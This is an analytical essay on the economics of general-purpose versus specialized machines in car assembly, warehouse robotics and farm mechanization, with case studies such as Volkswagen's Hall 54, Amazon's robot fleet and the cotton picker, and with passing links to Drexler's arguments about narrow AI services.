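Jürgens places the first industrial robot in a General Motors foundry in 1959, but Heßler places it at Ford in 1961. Unimation, the maker of the Unimate arm, was the first company to sell robots commercially, and such arms were meant to do many kinds of work. General Motors later called its plan for assembly-line robots PUMA, for Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly. The company specified a robot much like those that makers of humanoid robots now offer, one that would take up about as much room as a person and handle similar weights, so that robots and workers could stand side by side on the same line.

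In practice, early robots did a narrow range of work. They fed parts into machines, removed them and moved them between conveyors. General Motors had a welding robot in the early 1960s, and Daimler-Benz installed one for spot-welding car bodies in 1972. For a long time most firms only ran trials, because the first robots had little flexibility and good controls weren't possible until the microprocessor. Volkswagen built its own robots from 1972, but the guarding around each group of them helped slow their spread at its main plant in Wolfsburg. As late as 1983, the head of the company's works council said that most of its robots were in the press shop, body shop, paint shop and foundry.

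A robot arm's hand limits the jobs it can do. Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. One German supplier, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He has a commercial interest in this claim, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. Still, Schunk's range of more than 1,000 grippers suggests that factories buy a general-purpose arm and then choose a specialized hand for it.

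Robots took over some body welding from dedicated machines. When General Motors began building the Chevrolet Vega at Lordstown, Ohio, in 1970, the body shop was 95% automated, but robots made only 20% of the spot welds. Most of the automation consisted of dedicated machines that made many welds at once. By the end of the decade, Fiat's Ritmo had become the first car with a body built entirely by robots. Fiat's Robogate system could assemble several models on one line. At Volkswagen, where single-purpose machines had dominated through the 1970s, robots began to spread faster in the late 1980s.

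This counts against the idea that specialized machines will never be displaced, because a more general machine replaced them once it worked well enough and car makers had more models to build. But this was a limited success for generality, since the owner of a welding robot pays extra to be able to reprogram it when the car model changes and hardly uses that ability in between.

### Flexible manufacturing systems

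By the 1980s a firm could buy a flexible manufacturing system, a group of numerically controlled machines with a transport system and a central computer that sent each part to the right machine. Darrow (1986), in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, collected data on 300 computer-integrated machining facilities and classed 258 of them as such systems. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* surveyed 253 facilities and found rapid exponential growth in the United States, Japan and Western Europe, but not in Eastern Europe. It predicted that "factory-of-the-future" concepts would soon be widespread.

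Counts like these do not measure how flexible the factories were, because a firm can run a flexible system like a transfer line, making the same few parts year after year. Ramchandran Jaikumar found roughly this when he compared American and Japanese plants in "Postindustrial Manufacturing", a 1986 *Harvard Business Review* article. The two countries had similar equipment, but the Japanese plants made a much wider range of parts with it.

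If Jaikumar was right, many American firms paid for flexible machines but didn't use their flexibility. Other firms were using the same hardware well, so flexibility could still be valuable. Jaikumar's finding also fits Fine's point about the cost of developing skilled people. A firm without enough of them to write and test a program for every new part ends up using its flexible machine as a very expensive dedicated one.

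### General Motors in the 1980s

According to an OECD study that Jürgens cites, General Motors expected to have 1,600 robots by the end of 1982, 5,000 by 1985 and 14,000 by 1990, including 5,000 in assembly. Each robot was supposed to replace two workers. In a 1983 survey by an American engineering society, experts predicted that programmable machines would do about half of all final car assembly by around 1990.

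General Motors had already had one bad experience at Lordstown, where the line ran at 100 cars an hour when 60 was normal. Cars came off it with slashed upholstery and smashed windscreens, and in 1972 workers went on strike for three weeks. The company had changed little in final assembly except the pace, which was too fast for the machines as well, and a reorganization had upset the seniority rules that protected workers from layoffs. Although the *New York Times* described a rebellion against automation, Lordstown is better evidence about line speed and labour relations than about the choice of machine.

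Hamtramck, a new assembly plant in Detroit, was a more serious test. It had hundreds of robots, and driverless vehicles brought parts and engines to the line. General Motors intended the plant to match Toyota's cost per car, but costs rose. The workers did not understand the software, so when robots failed the company had to send for the manufacturer's technicians, and a major fault could stop the whole plant. Hamtramck also still employed 5,000 people, at least as many as an old-fashioned factory.

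Management deserves most of the blame, since robots were already welding car bodies successfully at Fiat. General Motors installed many unfamiliar systems at once, linked them so closely that a failure in one could stop the others, and did too little to train the people who kept them running. It was also trying to solve the wrong problem. When the researchers William Abernathy, Kim Clark and Alan Kantrow ranked the causes of Japan's productivity lead in 1981, they gave 40% of the weight to how firms organized production and only 10% to technology and the degree of automation. General Motors eventually gave up its high-technology strategy and set out to remodel all its plants by 1996 on the methods Toyota had introduced at NUMMI, the two companies' joint venture in California.

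### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen drew the same conclusion from Japanese firms' success as General Motors had. Its head of financial planning said in 1981 that Japanese firms were efficient because of robots and automation, and that Volkswagen had to catch up. Two years later the company opened Hall 54 at Wolfsburg, where machines would do much of the final assembly of the new Golf. Hall 54 automated 25% of final assembly, at a time when the worldwide figure was, according to Heßler, less than 5%.

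The company redesigned the car to an unusual extent to suit the machines. Engineers left the front of the body open so that a machine could insert the engine before a separate front-end module closed it. The redesign delayed the car by a year. Four manual lines merged into two automated ones and then separated again, because the automated sections worked in cycles of 11 to 25 seconds, faster than people could work or the union agreement allowed. Machines installed the engine, tank, exhaust, battery, brake lines and spare wheel, and shut the tailgate. After these changes, about 4,000 people did the work that had previously required 5,000.

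But the lines kept stopping, and production engineers nicknamed the hall *Hölle 54* (Hell 54). A production engineer explained that the robots worked only when everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and the press and body shops often sent parts that did not. If a screw had a badly cut thread, the machine drove it in anyway. The monitoring system detected the fault and stopped the process, and a person had to find and fix the problem. The hall had 85 specially trained line leaders to diagnose faults and 130 maintenance workers to look after the machines. Another 60 people loaded parts, a job so dull that the works council complained about it.

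These people stepped in after something had gone wrong, and none of them approved the machines' actions in advance. So the hall is good evidence that machines which act alone may need a lot of human help, but it is no evidence that firms will want a person to approve each step.

A growing number of variants caused a different problem. In 1986 and 1987 Volkswagen introduced the Golf Syncro, a four-wheel-drive version with many additional parts. Some cars now needed far more work than others, and workers on the line lost time whenever a simpler car came past. The company kept the standard engine-and-axle units on the line. For the more complicated units, driverless vehicles collected the parts and took them to a separate bay, where two people assembled each unit by hand before the vehicle returned it to the line. Volkswagen thus used dedicated equipment for the common version and people for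 the rare ones in the same building, which closely fits the cost models.

It is less clear what kind of machine had failed, because Heßler and Jürgens describe the equipment differently. Heßler writes about robots throughout, some of which had sensors and imitated hand movements. Jürgens writes that the hall had very few industrial robots and relied mainly on transfer equipment, which was more adaptable than earlier versions but still limited. If he is right, Hall 54 was at least as much a failure of specialized machines as of general ones. "Failure" may also be too strong a word. Volkswagen saved a thousand wages a year, which is substantial, but it had to weigh that against the price of the equipment, the stoppages and a year's delay to its most important car.

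Bad management would be a convenient explanation here too, but other car makers that tried the same thing had similar results.

| Plant | Share of final assembly automated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, Hall 54 (1983) | 25% | Frequent stoppages; too little flexibility for new variants |
| Fiat, Cassino (late 1980s) | 22% | Too much downtime; productivity and quality below expectations |
| Toyota, Tahara 4 (1989) | About 20% | Toyota judged it a failure within a few years |

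Bad management is a weak explanation for Toyota's difficulties, because other carmakers were copying its production methods. Circumstances may have changed more than the technology did. Toyota had automated partly because it could not recruit enough workers, and that shortage eased when Japan's economic boom ended in the early 1990s. Still, three experienced companies struggled at roughly the same level of automation, and the most likely common cause is that final assembly involved too much variation, in the parts and in the cars, for the machines of the 1980s.

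Tesla had a similar experience a generation later, when it struggled to increase production. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that the company had automated excessively. Because he ran the company, his admission is decent evidence that Tesla made a mistake, and it fits the pattern of the earlier cases. But a company can automate too much because the machines are too narrow for the job, because they are too immature, or because it installs them faster than its engineers can get them working. Musk's remark is compatible with all three explanations, so the Tesla case adds less to the argument than its fame suggests.

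### Rethink Robotics

All these car makers spent heavily on equipment for one place in one plant. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, instead offered robots that a factory could easily retrain for another job. Brooks writes that the company, which later closed, sold thousands of its two models, Baxter and Sawyer, to factories around the world.

Easy retraining removes only part of the work of a changeover. A factory that moves a robot to a new job needs a suitable gripper as well as a new program, and the parts have to arrive where the robot can pick them up. Rethink's robot could learn a much wider range of tasks than its grippers could handle. Customers could choose between suction cups and a pair of electric fingers, and Brooks says the only difference between those fingers and ones he used at Stanford in the 1970s was a camera in the newer hand.

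Under Whitney's price-time rule, a robot that is slower than a worker has to be correspondingly cheaper. A retrainable robot has to meet that test in every job its owner gives it, or stand idle between the jobs where it does.

Sales in the thousands show that some factories wanted such a machine, but not that it was cheaper than a worker or a simple dedicated device. Companies can close for reasons that have little to do with the product, so Rethink's closure does not prove that general-purpose robots don't sell. At most, it suggests that making a robot easy to program was not enough, since programming was only one of the obstacles to giving a robot a new task.

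### People in final assembly

Around 1992, Takahiro Fujimoto surveyed eleven Japanese car makers. Jürgens reports that on their most automated lines, machines did over 90% of the work in machining, pressing and body building, but at most 10% in final assembly. The companies did not all define automation in the same way, but differences in definition could not explain such a wide gap. Volkswagen's figures for 1986 show the same pattern, with 90% in the press shop, 80% in the body shop, about 40% in the paint shop and 25% in assembly. Jürgens doubts that the Japanese figures would be very different in the early 2020s.

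The order of the shops roughly follows how much variety each one handles. A press makes one shape thousands of times before anyone changes the die, and a body shop welds a few models. By the time a car reaches final assembly, customers have chosen their engines, seats, wiring and trim, and hundreds of flexible or awkwardly shaped parts have to go into hard-to-reach spaces. Bright had already written in the 1950s that "automatic assembly is the glaring weak spot". He thought no machine matched human versatility, sensitivity and judgment.

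According to Heßler, the machines in Hall 54 could carry out a prescribed movement more precisely than any worker, but they could not judge whether an odd-looking screw was usable, work out why a part did not fit, or decide what to do about it. Workers learn to do these things from experience, often without being able to explain how. Heßler limits the point to the robots of the period. That limit is sensible because a machine that learned from examples might acquire some of the same judgment, and nothing in the car makers' experience rules that out.

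People also make it easier to vary the amount of work on each car. In the 1980s Opel, General Motors' European arm, moved the assembly of doors and dashboards off the main line and onto separate islands. A job there could last up to ten minutes, compared with two on the line, and its length could depend on the version of the car. Efficiency improved considerably, but the workers liked the islands less than the line because anyone could now see how fast each of them was working.

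By about 1990, final assembly employed more than half of the workforce in Japanese car making, and companies were finding it hard to recruit. A committee of Japanese engineers proposed automating 40 to 50% of assembly, but the proposal became less urgent when the boom ended and workers were easier to find. How much of this work firms tried to automate therefore depended partly on the price and supply of labour, and their success depended partly on what the machines could do. A general-purpose robot would compete with these workers, but the dedicated equipment in the press shop would be much harder to replace.

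Toyota changed its approach after Tahara. At its Kyushu plant, which opened in 1992, it automated mainly the most physically demanding tasks. It divided the assembly line into eleven sections with buffers between them, so that each could stop for five to ten minutes without holding up the next. According to the company's official history, defects fell by nearly 80% and productivity rose by 10% compared with conventional long lines. These are Toyota's own figures, and the plant differed from others in several ways, but they suggest how much a firm could gain by rearranging human work instead of replacing it.

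In 2018 Toyota went further at its Takaoka plant, opening a new assembly hall with a single robot, which it presented as a model for the future. It had removed equipment that tied a job to one spot on the floor, so the line could in principle take any number of different models, and managers could lengthen or shorten it by adding or removing workplaces. The planners were thinking of the sudden falls in production after the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima disaster. During such a fall, a company with a factory full of dedicated machines would have to keep paying for them while they stood idle.

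## Warehouses: fleets of specialized robots under shared software

A warehouse operator has to handle whatever its customers buy, so it can rarely redesign the product to suit a machine the way Volkswagen did with the Golf, but it can redesign the building. In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk the aisles and take the items for each order off the shelves. A robot that took over the whole job would have to find its way through the aisles, recognize each item and lift it out undamaged. Kiva Systems, a company in Massachusetts, automated only the walking. Its robot was a low motorized platform that carried shelves to a person who stayed in one place.

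### Bringing shelves to people

Engineers call this arrangement goods-to-person. It works in a cycle:

- Workers fill portable shelving units, called pods, with a mixture of products.
- When an order comes in, software chooses a pod that contains the item, a robot to fetch it and a station to receive it.
- The robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to the station, where a person takes out the item.
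- The robot returns the pod to storage, often in a different place.

The last step lets the system rearrange its stock throughout the day, as *Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (2018) points out. Amazon also spreads each product over several pods, according to *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2024), so the software usually has more than one to choose from.

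The robot needs few abilities because the building makes its job easy. It reads its position from markers on the floor, the pods are built for it to lift, and only authorized specialists may enter the storage area.

Since the robots work in parallel, one breakdown should disrupt much less work than it would in Drexler's chain of devices. But because they share a floor, one stopped robot can hold up a good deal more than its own work. BTW Media's analysis of Amazon's robots describes a 2019 MIT project on what happens when a robot fails or runs over a fallen product. Staff may have to close a much larger area before they can enter safely, which blocks travel lanes and leaves pickers waiting.

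### Amazon's fleet

Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million (Fortune, 2025). Kiva had sold its systems to other businesses, but Amazon has since been the main user of its own robots. It had more than 520,000 shelf-carrying robots by 2022, and in mid-2025 it sent its millionth robot of any kind to a warehouse in Japan. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News* (Wilkins, 2026) still gave the count as "over 1 million" in October 2026, alongside a workforce of 1.5 million.

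Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that most of these robots move things around. According to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article that drew on the interview, only several thousand are arms that can grasp a product or package. That is less than 1% of the fleet, but Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

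| Robot | Task |
|---|---|
| Hercules | Carries pods across a closed floor |
| Titan | Does the same with loads up to twice as heavy |
| Proteus | Moves carts of packages to the loading dock, among people |
| Robin | Lifts packages from a conveyor onto mobile robots |
| Cardinal | Puts packages of up to 50 pounds into carts |
| Sparrow | Moves single products between containers |
| Vulcan | Puts products into crowded pods and takes them out |

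Most of these work at a site in Shreveport, Louisiana, where Amazon counts eight robotic systems, including a storage system called Sequoia and a machine that makes paper bags to fit each order. Amazon has also kept refining the same specialized machines. Hercules can carry about 567 kilograms, but it is 10 centimetres shorter than its predecessor, at 20 centimetres high, and has half as many parts.

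Specialized machines can fail too. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms, in October 2025. Amazon later added a note to the announcement, dated 25 February 2026, that it no longer used Blue Jay. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) pointed to cost, complexity and the difficulty of scaling up from a test site. The successful models in the table are ones Amazon kept, so a fair estimate of what specialization costs would also include the ones it dropped. Blue Jay's withdrawal is not an argument for general-purpose robots, because Blue Jay was built only for warehouse work.

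Proteus is becoming a little more general. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled an upgraded version that workers can instruct in ordinary language, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The new version can also work beyond the loading docks. Both are mainly changes in software, and the robot's body still only moves loads.

### Grid storage

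Grid systems change the warehouse layout further. AutoStore, a Norwegian company, stacks standard plastic bins in columns with no aisles between them. Robots run on rails across the top, lift out a bin and lower it to a person at the edge. If the bin is deep in a stack, a robot first has to move the bins above it. Robots put used bins back on top, so popular products stay near the surface without anyone planning it. The system saves a lot of floor space, but it only works for products that fit in a bin.

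By the end of 2025 AutoStore had more than 1,950 systems in over 65 countries. In one respect these systems are better evidence than Amazon's much larger fleet, because AutoStore's customers are separate companies that could have bought something else.

Ocado, a British online grocer, builds similar grids for its own orders and for supermarkets abroad, and has begun to put picking arms on top of them. In November 2025 its American partner Kroger said it would close three of the automated centres it had built with Ocado, and expected a charge of about $2.6 billion. Kroger planned to fill more online orders from its ordinary shops, where people do the picking. A grid has to earn back its cost from orders within reach of one building, while a grocer with thousands of shops already has shelves and staff close to its customers, so the closures don't show that the robots worked badly.

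### Picking single items

Pods and bins are easy to move partly because they are uniform. Specialized machines have had the most trouble picking individual products, which vary. Amazon ran public contests for picking robots from 2015 to 2017. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) gives the human standard as 5 to 10 seconds per item and notes that the contest's shelves were far less crowded than real ones. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports that the winning team in the last contest succeeded on 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt.

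Amazon had more success with packages, which usually have a surface that suction cups can hold. By 2023 its Robin arms were handling up to 6 million a day (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). In a live comparison, a program that had learned from past picks which grasp was likely to work raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, cutting failures by almost a fifth.

Some picking failures are far more disruptive than others. If an arm fails to lift an item out of a container, it can try again. If it drops the item on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and if it lifts two items at once, the mistake causes further errors later in the process. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes a week's trial of about 17,000 picks. In that trial, a better model was expected to reduce dropped items by 41% but reduce double picks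 by only 2%, a difference that an average success rate can hide.

Vulcan does the hardest version of the job, putting items into the fabric compartments of Amazon's pods, which have elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. Workers do this by hand more than 14 billion times a year. A person typically holds the band and pushes the contents aside with one hand, then inserts the new item with the other. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes how Amazon's engineers split these movements between separate devices. One machine turns the item to the right angle while another hooks the bands out of the way. An arm then pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank and feeds the item in from small conveyors built into its gripper. The engineers preferred "specialized manipulators rather than fewer, generalized robots" because separate devices could work at the same time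 and do each task more reliably.

They had people check the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stored, but still held for another try | 9.3% |
| Something fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Something was damaged | 0.2% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

In March 2025 the robots stored 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stored 243. At that speed and error rate, each robot would cause about a dozen defects an hour, mostly by dropping items on the floor. Hudson and colleagues consider even the damage rate important, because a system that damages more than a very small share of items would not be commercially viable.

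The system also needs one person for every three robots to inspect incoming items and feed them in. In 20 hours, a robot would store roughly as much as a person could in a little over 18, but it would use nearly 7 hours of the feeder's time. It would therefore save just under 12 hours of work a day, not counting time spent on repairs or picking items up off the floor. If labour costs $25 an hour and the robot runs every day, it saves about $107,000 a year. If equipment must return 38% of its price annually, as Whitney requires, that saving would justify paying about $280,000 for each robot and everything around it. Amazon has not published the actual price, so nobody outside the company can say whether it is above or below that figure.

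Amazon is more selective about which items Vulcan takes out. Before Amazon sends a request to Vulcan's picking station, software examines photographs of the compartment. It checks whether the robot could identify the item, whether anything blocks it, whether there is room to lift it over the front edge, and whether a suction cup could hold it. Requests that fail any of these checks go to people. From January to March 2025, the station received 6,561 requests, most of which had passed this filter. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded with 4,690.

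That is 91% of the attempts but only 71% of the requests. The lower figure is more useful to a buyer, but even it overstates what the robot can do, because the filter had already removed many of the hardest items. Before Amazon added the filter, the robot refused more than 60% of the requested items because it could find no safe way to pick them. Each refusal at the station also adds traffic, since another robot has to carry the whole pod to a person.

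Park and colleagues explain that picking items from a shelf is harder than lifting them straight out of a box, where gravity keeps the neighbouring items in place. An item pulled sideways off a shelf may bring its neighbours with it. atomsfrontier argues in *The Box Does Half the Picking* that Amazon's growing use of rigid plastic containers, called totes, is a response to this problem. A robot with a camera and a suction cup can pick from a tidy tote, but picking from a crowded fabric pod requires a sense of touch. If that is right, Amazon is changing the surroundings so that a simpler robot arm is good enough, as Kiva did for robots that carry shelves.

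### Stretch and Digit

Boston Dynamics, an American company best known for robots that walk, also became more specialized when it turned to warehouses. Its earlier robot Handle balanced on two wheeled legs. In 2021 the company unveiled Stretch, an arm with a suction gripper on a stable wheeled base, whose first job was to unload boxes from trucks and containers. In May 2025 the logistics company DHL signed a memorandum of understanding, which is weaker than an order, to take another 1,000 Stretch robots. DHL said Stretch could unload up to 700 boxes an hour, which is a peak rate rather than an average. Boston Dynamics gave up legs for this job, though it has continued to develop a humanoid for factories.

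Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, is a closer test of the general-purpose alternative. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO signed a multi-year agreement to use Digits at a warehouse in Georgia that handles clothing for the brand Spanx. The Digits move totes from mobile robots to conveyors. GXO pays for them as a service instead of buying them, which leaves Agility with more of the risk that they perform poorly or soon become obsolete.

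Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. If the count began with the contract, that is fewer than 300 per working day for the whole site. The total is good evidence that a humanoid can do paid work over many months, but not that it does so cheaply. Digit's job is also narrow. It moves totes between two other machines, and a fixed transfer device could probably do the same if the volume justified installing one. Digit's advantage is that GXO could start using it without rebuilding the conveyor.

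### The coordinating software

Amazon's warehouses resemble Drexler's comprehensive AI services more closely than any of the car factories do. Each robot has a narrow job, and software with a much broader scope assigns the robots their tasks. The Hercules robot avoids obstacles by itself, but a central planning program directs it overall. In 2025 Amazon added DeepFleet, a foundation model trained on the movements of its robots. Dresser compared it to a traffic management system for a crowded city (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

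Amazon says that DeepFleet will improve the robot fleet's travel times by 10%, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. BTW Media notes that Amazon's researchers tested how well the models predicted the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds, using a week of data from seven warehouses. Better predictions may well lead to better routes, but the researchers did not publish a comparison of similar sites with and without DeepFleet.

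The coordinating software manages thousands of machines across a whole building, but it only determines where robots should go and which pods they should carry. It doesn't need a model of how to grasp a bottle of shampoo. This matters for Drexler's argument because it shows that a system with narrow abilities can have broad responsibilities, so a collection of narrow machines does not necessarily need a general agent in charge of it.

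The coordinator also acts without approval. If a thousand robots each needed a new route every minute, a person approving them one by one would have 0.06 seconds for each. Amazon uses software differently for slower decisions. It announced Project Eluna alongside Blue Jay as an "agentic" model, but Eluna's job is to help the people who run a site make better-informed decisions, which is fairly close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. Amazon has thus fully automated the fast decisions and kept people in charge of some slower ones, roughly as one would expect from Branwen's arithmetic and Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions.

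The resemblance is limited because people, rather than further services, do most of what the robots in Amazon's warehouses can't, from picking awkward items to recovering broken machines. Human engineers also design each new robot. Fourteen years after Amazon bought Kiva, the specialized robots still depend on a large, general-purpose human workforce. The warehouses are good evidence that specialized units and a coordinator can work together at a huge scale, but much weaker evidence that such a system can do without general intelligence.

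### Who can afford to rebuild

Companies that sell specialized robots see these results as evidence against humanoids. Romain Moulin, chief executive of the warehouse-robot company Exotec, calls humanoids "the wrong tool for most industrial applications today". In *Beyond the humanoid hype*, Moulin (2025) asks whether anyone would choose a humanoid over a dishwasher to wash the dishes, pricing the humanoid at $50,000 to $250,000 and the dishwasher at $1,000. Exotec competes with humanoid makers for customers, so he has an incentive to choose a favourable example. Someone also still has to load and empty the dishwasher, which is much the same work that goods-to-person systems leave to people.

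His own figures also suggest that specialized robots can be hard to justify financially. He writes that most makers promise that their robots will pay for themselves in about five years. A robot that does so saves a fifth of its price each year, so it can't give the 25% annual return in Whitney's example however long it lasts. To return 10%, it would need to last a little over seven years. A large company that owns its buildings can plan that far ahead more easily than a contractor whose customers may leave in three years.

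Amazon's costs would settle much of this, but Amazon does not report them separately. It estimated that its newest sites would be 25% more productive, but those sites also need 30% more maintenance, reliability and engineering staff. The productivity estimate covers whole buildings, so it includes the effects of a new layout, new software and better stock placement as well as the robots. Amazon builds the robots for its own use, so they have no market price.

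Amazon's long record of buying shelf-carrying robots is still strong evidence that they beat people walking the aisles, at least for Amazon. No capable general-purpose robot was on sale in 2012, so the record is much weaker evidence of how they would compare with one today. Most other warehouses also differ from Amazon's. A firm in a leased building, with fewer orders and a changing list of customers, can't spread the cost of a custom floor over billions of items. It might reasonably accept a slower robot that it could take along when the lease ended.

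## Farms: general tractors, specialized harvesters and seasonal work

A farm machine often has work for only a few weeks a year, because crops need planting, weeding and harvesting at particular times. It also has to work outdoors, on uneven ground, among plants that vary. The short seasons favour a general machine that can move from one job to the next, but only specialized machines have been able to do some of the more awkward jobs, so American farms bought both kinds.

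### The tractor

A tractor is a general source of power. It tows implements such as ploughs and planters, and may also drive their moving parts. Each implement does one kind of work, and the farmer swaps implements when the work changes.

The earliest tractors were not general enough to matter much. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* recounts that steam traction engines could weigh more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was small and cheap, but it stood too low to pass over growing corn or cotton. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 estimate that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations in growing grain but only 38% of those in row crops. A typical corn farm needed four to six horses for the work its tractor couldn't do, and five or six could run the whole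 farm, so the tractor replaced hardly any horses. Manufacturers also sold motor cultivators for weeding between the rows, but these cost a lot for a machine with one use.

International Harvester began work on a more versatile tractor in 1919. Two years later its executives voted to stop funding it, and the project survived only because the firm's president provided special funds. The resulting tractor, the Farmall, went into commercial production in 1925. Its high clearance and adjustable wheel spacing let it straddle crop rows, and a shaft from its engine could power the implement behind it.

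General-purpose models like this made up 38% of American tractor sales in 1935 and 85% by 1940, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Gross, using serial numbers from four leading makers, dates the change a few years earlier. By either dating, a general machine had almost completely displaced a narrower one within about fifteen years. Differences between counties are also consistent with this change. In the late 1920s tractors spread faster in counties that grew more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed.

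| Year | US farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (horsepower) | 72.3% | 97% |

The rest of the horsepower came from horses and mules, and about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor in 1940 still kept some. Farmers already owned the animals, so it made sense to go on using them for a while. Olmstead and Rhode warn against reading this long overlap as a sign that animals and tractors were equally good.

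The horse was also a general-purpose machine, so its replacement by the tractor is little evidence for or against generality. Its serious weakness in seasonal work was that it ate all year. An idle tractor ties up money but burns no fuel, whereas a mature horse needed about three acres of cropland for feed even when it had no work. American horses and mules consumed the output of some 93 million acres in 1915, compared with 5 million in 1960.

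### Harvesters and the crops that suit them

Unlike tractors, harvesting machines were specialized for one crop or a few similar ones. The grain combine cuts the crop and separates the grain from the stalks in a single pass. *Mechanization in Agriculture* (Bainer, 1969) describes an early combine that harvested 600 acres of wheat in California in 1854. Grain was a good crop to start with because the kernels are hard and a field of wheat ripens more or less together, so the machine can cut every stalk without examining each one.

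Farmers first pulled their combines with animals or tractors, but they increasingly chose self-propelled models. This shifted work from the general-purpose tractor to a specialized machine, even though the buyer had to pay for a second engine that sat idle for most of the year. Modern combines keep some flexibility because farmers can swap the front section to harvest either wheat or corn.

Mechanizing the cotton harvest took more preparation. In 1946 Congress funded a project to adapt every aspect of growing cotton to machine picking, and International Harvester began commercial production of its picker in 1948. The machine pushes rotating, barbed spindles through the plant, and the moistened barbs pull out the fibre. Engineers also had to redesign the gins, because machine-picked cotton contained more moisture and debris. According to *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and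 Grove, 2008), machines harvested a tenth of the American crop by 1951 and nine-tenths about sixteen years later.

International Harvester estimated in 1947 that it might sell 7,113 cotton pickers in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. One reason is that cotton yields rose by 74% between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, which gave each machine more to pick per acre. Forecasters who treat the crop as fixed will tend to underestimate the market for a specialized machine if breeders and growers are changing the crop.

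The processing tomato, which goes into sauce and ketchup, is the extreme case. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, set out in 1942 to breed a tomato that a machine could harvest. The work took him about twenty years, according to UC Davis' *Gordie C. Hanna*. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949 to work on the harvester.

Their machine cuts the whole plant and shakes off the fruit, so it can go through a field only once. If a plant's tomatoes ripened at an even rate over five weeks and each stayed good for one week, only about a fifth of them would be usable in a single pass. Hanna therefore selected vines that set their fruit within a short period (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*). The fruit also had to come off the vine easily and survive the handling. Its blocky shape, which kept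 it from rolling away, earned it the name "square tomato".

A person who picks by hand judges each tomato separately. Hanna's variety made most of those judgments unnecessary, so a machine that could make very few of them became good enough. UC Davis says he had to rank flavour below compatibility with the machinery. Ketchup makers could accept worse flavour more easily than people buying tomatoes for salad.

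American growers picked essentially all processing tomatoes by hand in 1963 and mostly by machine in 1968, and harvesting costs fell by half, according to Invention & Technology's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester*. A working machine had existed since 1959, but growers adopted it widely only after the bracero program, which brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts, ended in 1964 and reduced the supply of labour. Ohio, which also grew tomatoes but had hardly used braceros, saw no comparable jump in machine harvesting. Evidently, buyers may not adopt a working specialized machine for some years if they can hire people at a low enough wage.

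### Six weeks of work a year

Seasonal work makes utilization the main difficulty for any specialized farm machine. Suppose a harvester costs $200,000 and has to return 38% of its price each year, as in Whitney's assembly model. Its owner must then recover $76,000 a year, however much or little the machine does. At 60 hours of work a week, the cost of the equipment alone is:

| Weeks of work a year | Hours | Equipment cost per hour |
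|---|---|---|
| 6 | 360 | $211 |
| 12 | 720 | $106 |
| 24 | 1,440 | $53 |
| 48 | 2,880 | $26 |

A machine used for six weeks a year spreads its cost over an eighth as many hours as one used for 48 weeks. If labour costs $25 an hour, the six-week machine has to do the work of more than eight people to cover its cost, while the 48-week machine has to do the work of just over one. These figures leave out fuel, repairs and the operator's wages.

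The comparison overstates the cost of seasonal use a little, because a machine that works so little should wear out slowly. If it lasts fifteen years instead of five and the owner still wants a 25% return, the cost for six weeks' use falls to $144 an hour. That is still more than five times the cost for year-round use, and the owner risks a much better machine coming onto the market in the meantime.

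Cotton provides some evidence for this. Pickers in the western states could run for four times as many hours per season as those in the South, because the growing season was longer and less rain fell at harvest. Western yields were also almost double those of the Southeast. At the same speed through the field, a western machine would have gathered nearly eight times as much cotton in a season, so the fixed cost per pound would have been about an eighth as high. The average western state reached 10% machine harvesting in 1951, and the average southeastern state in 1960. The West also had flatter fields, fewer weeds and better-educated farmers, so utilization can't explain the whole gap. But Heinicke and Grove found that a 4% fall in the cost of machine picking was associated with a rise of nearly two percentage points in the share of cotton picked by machine.

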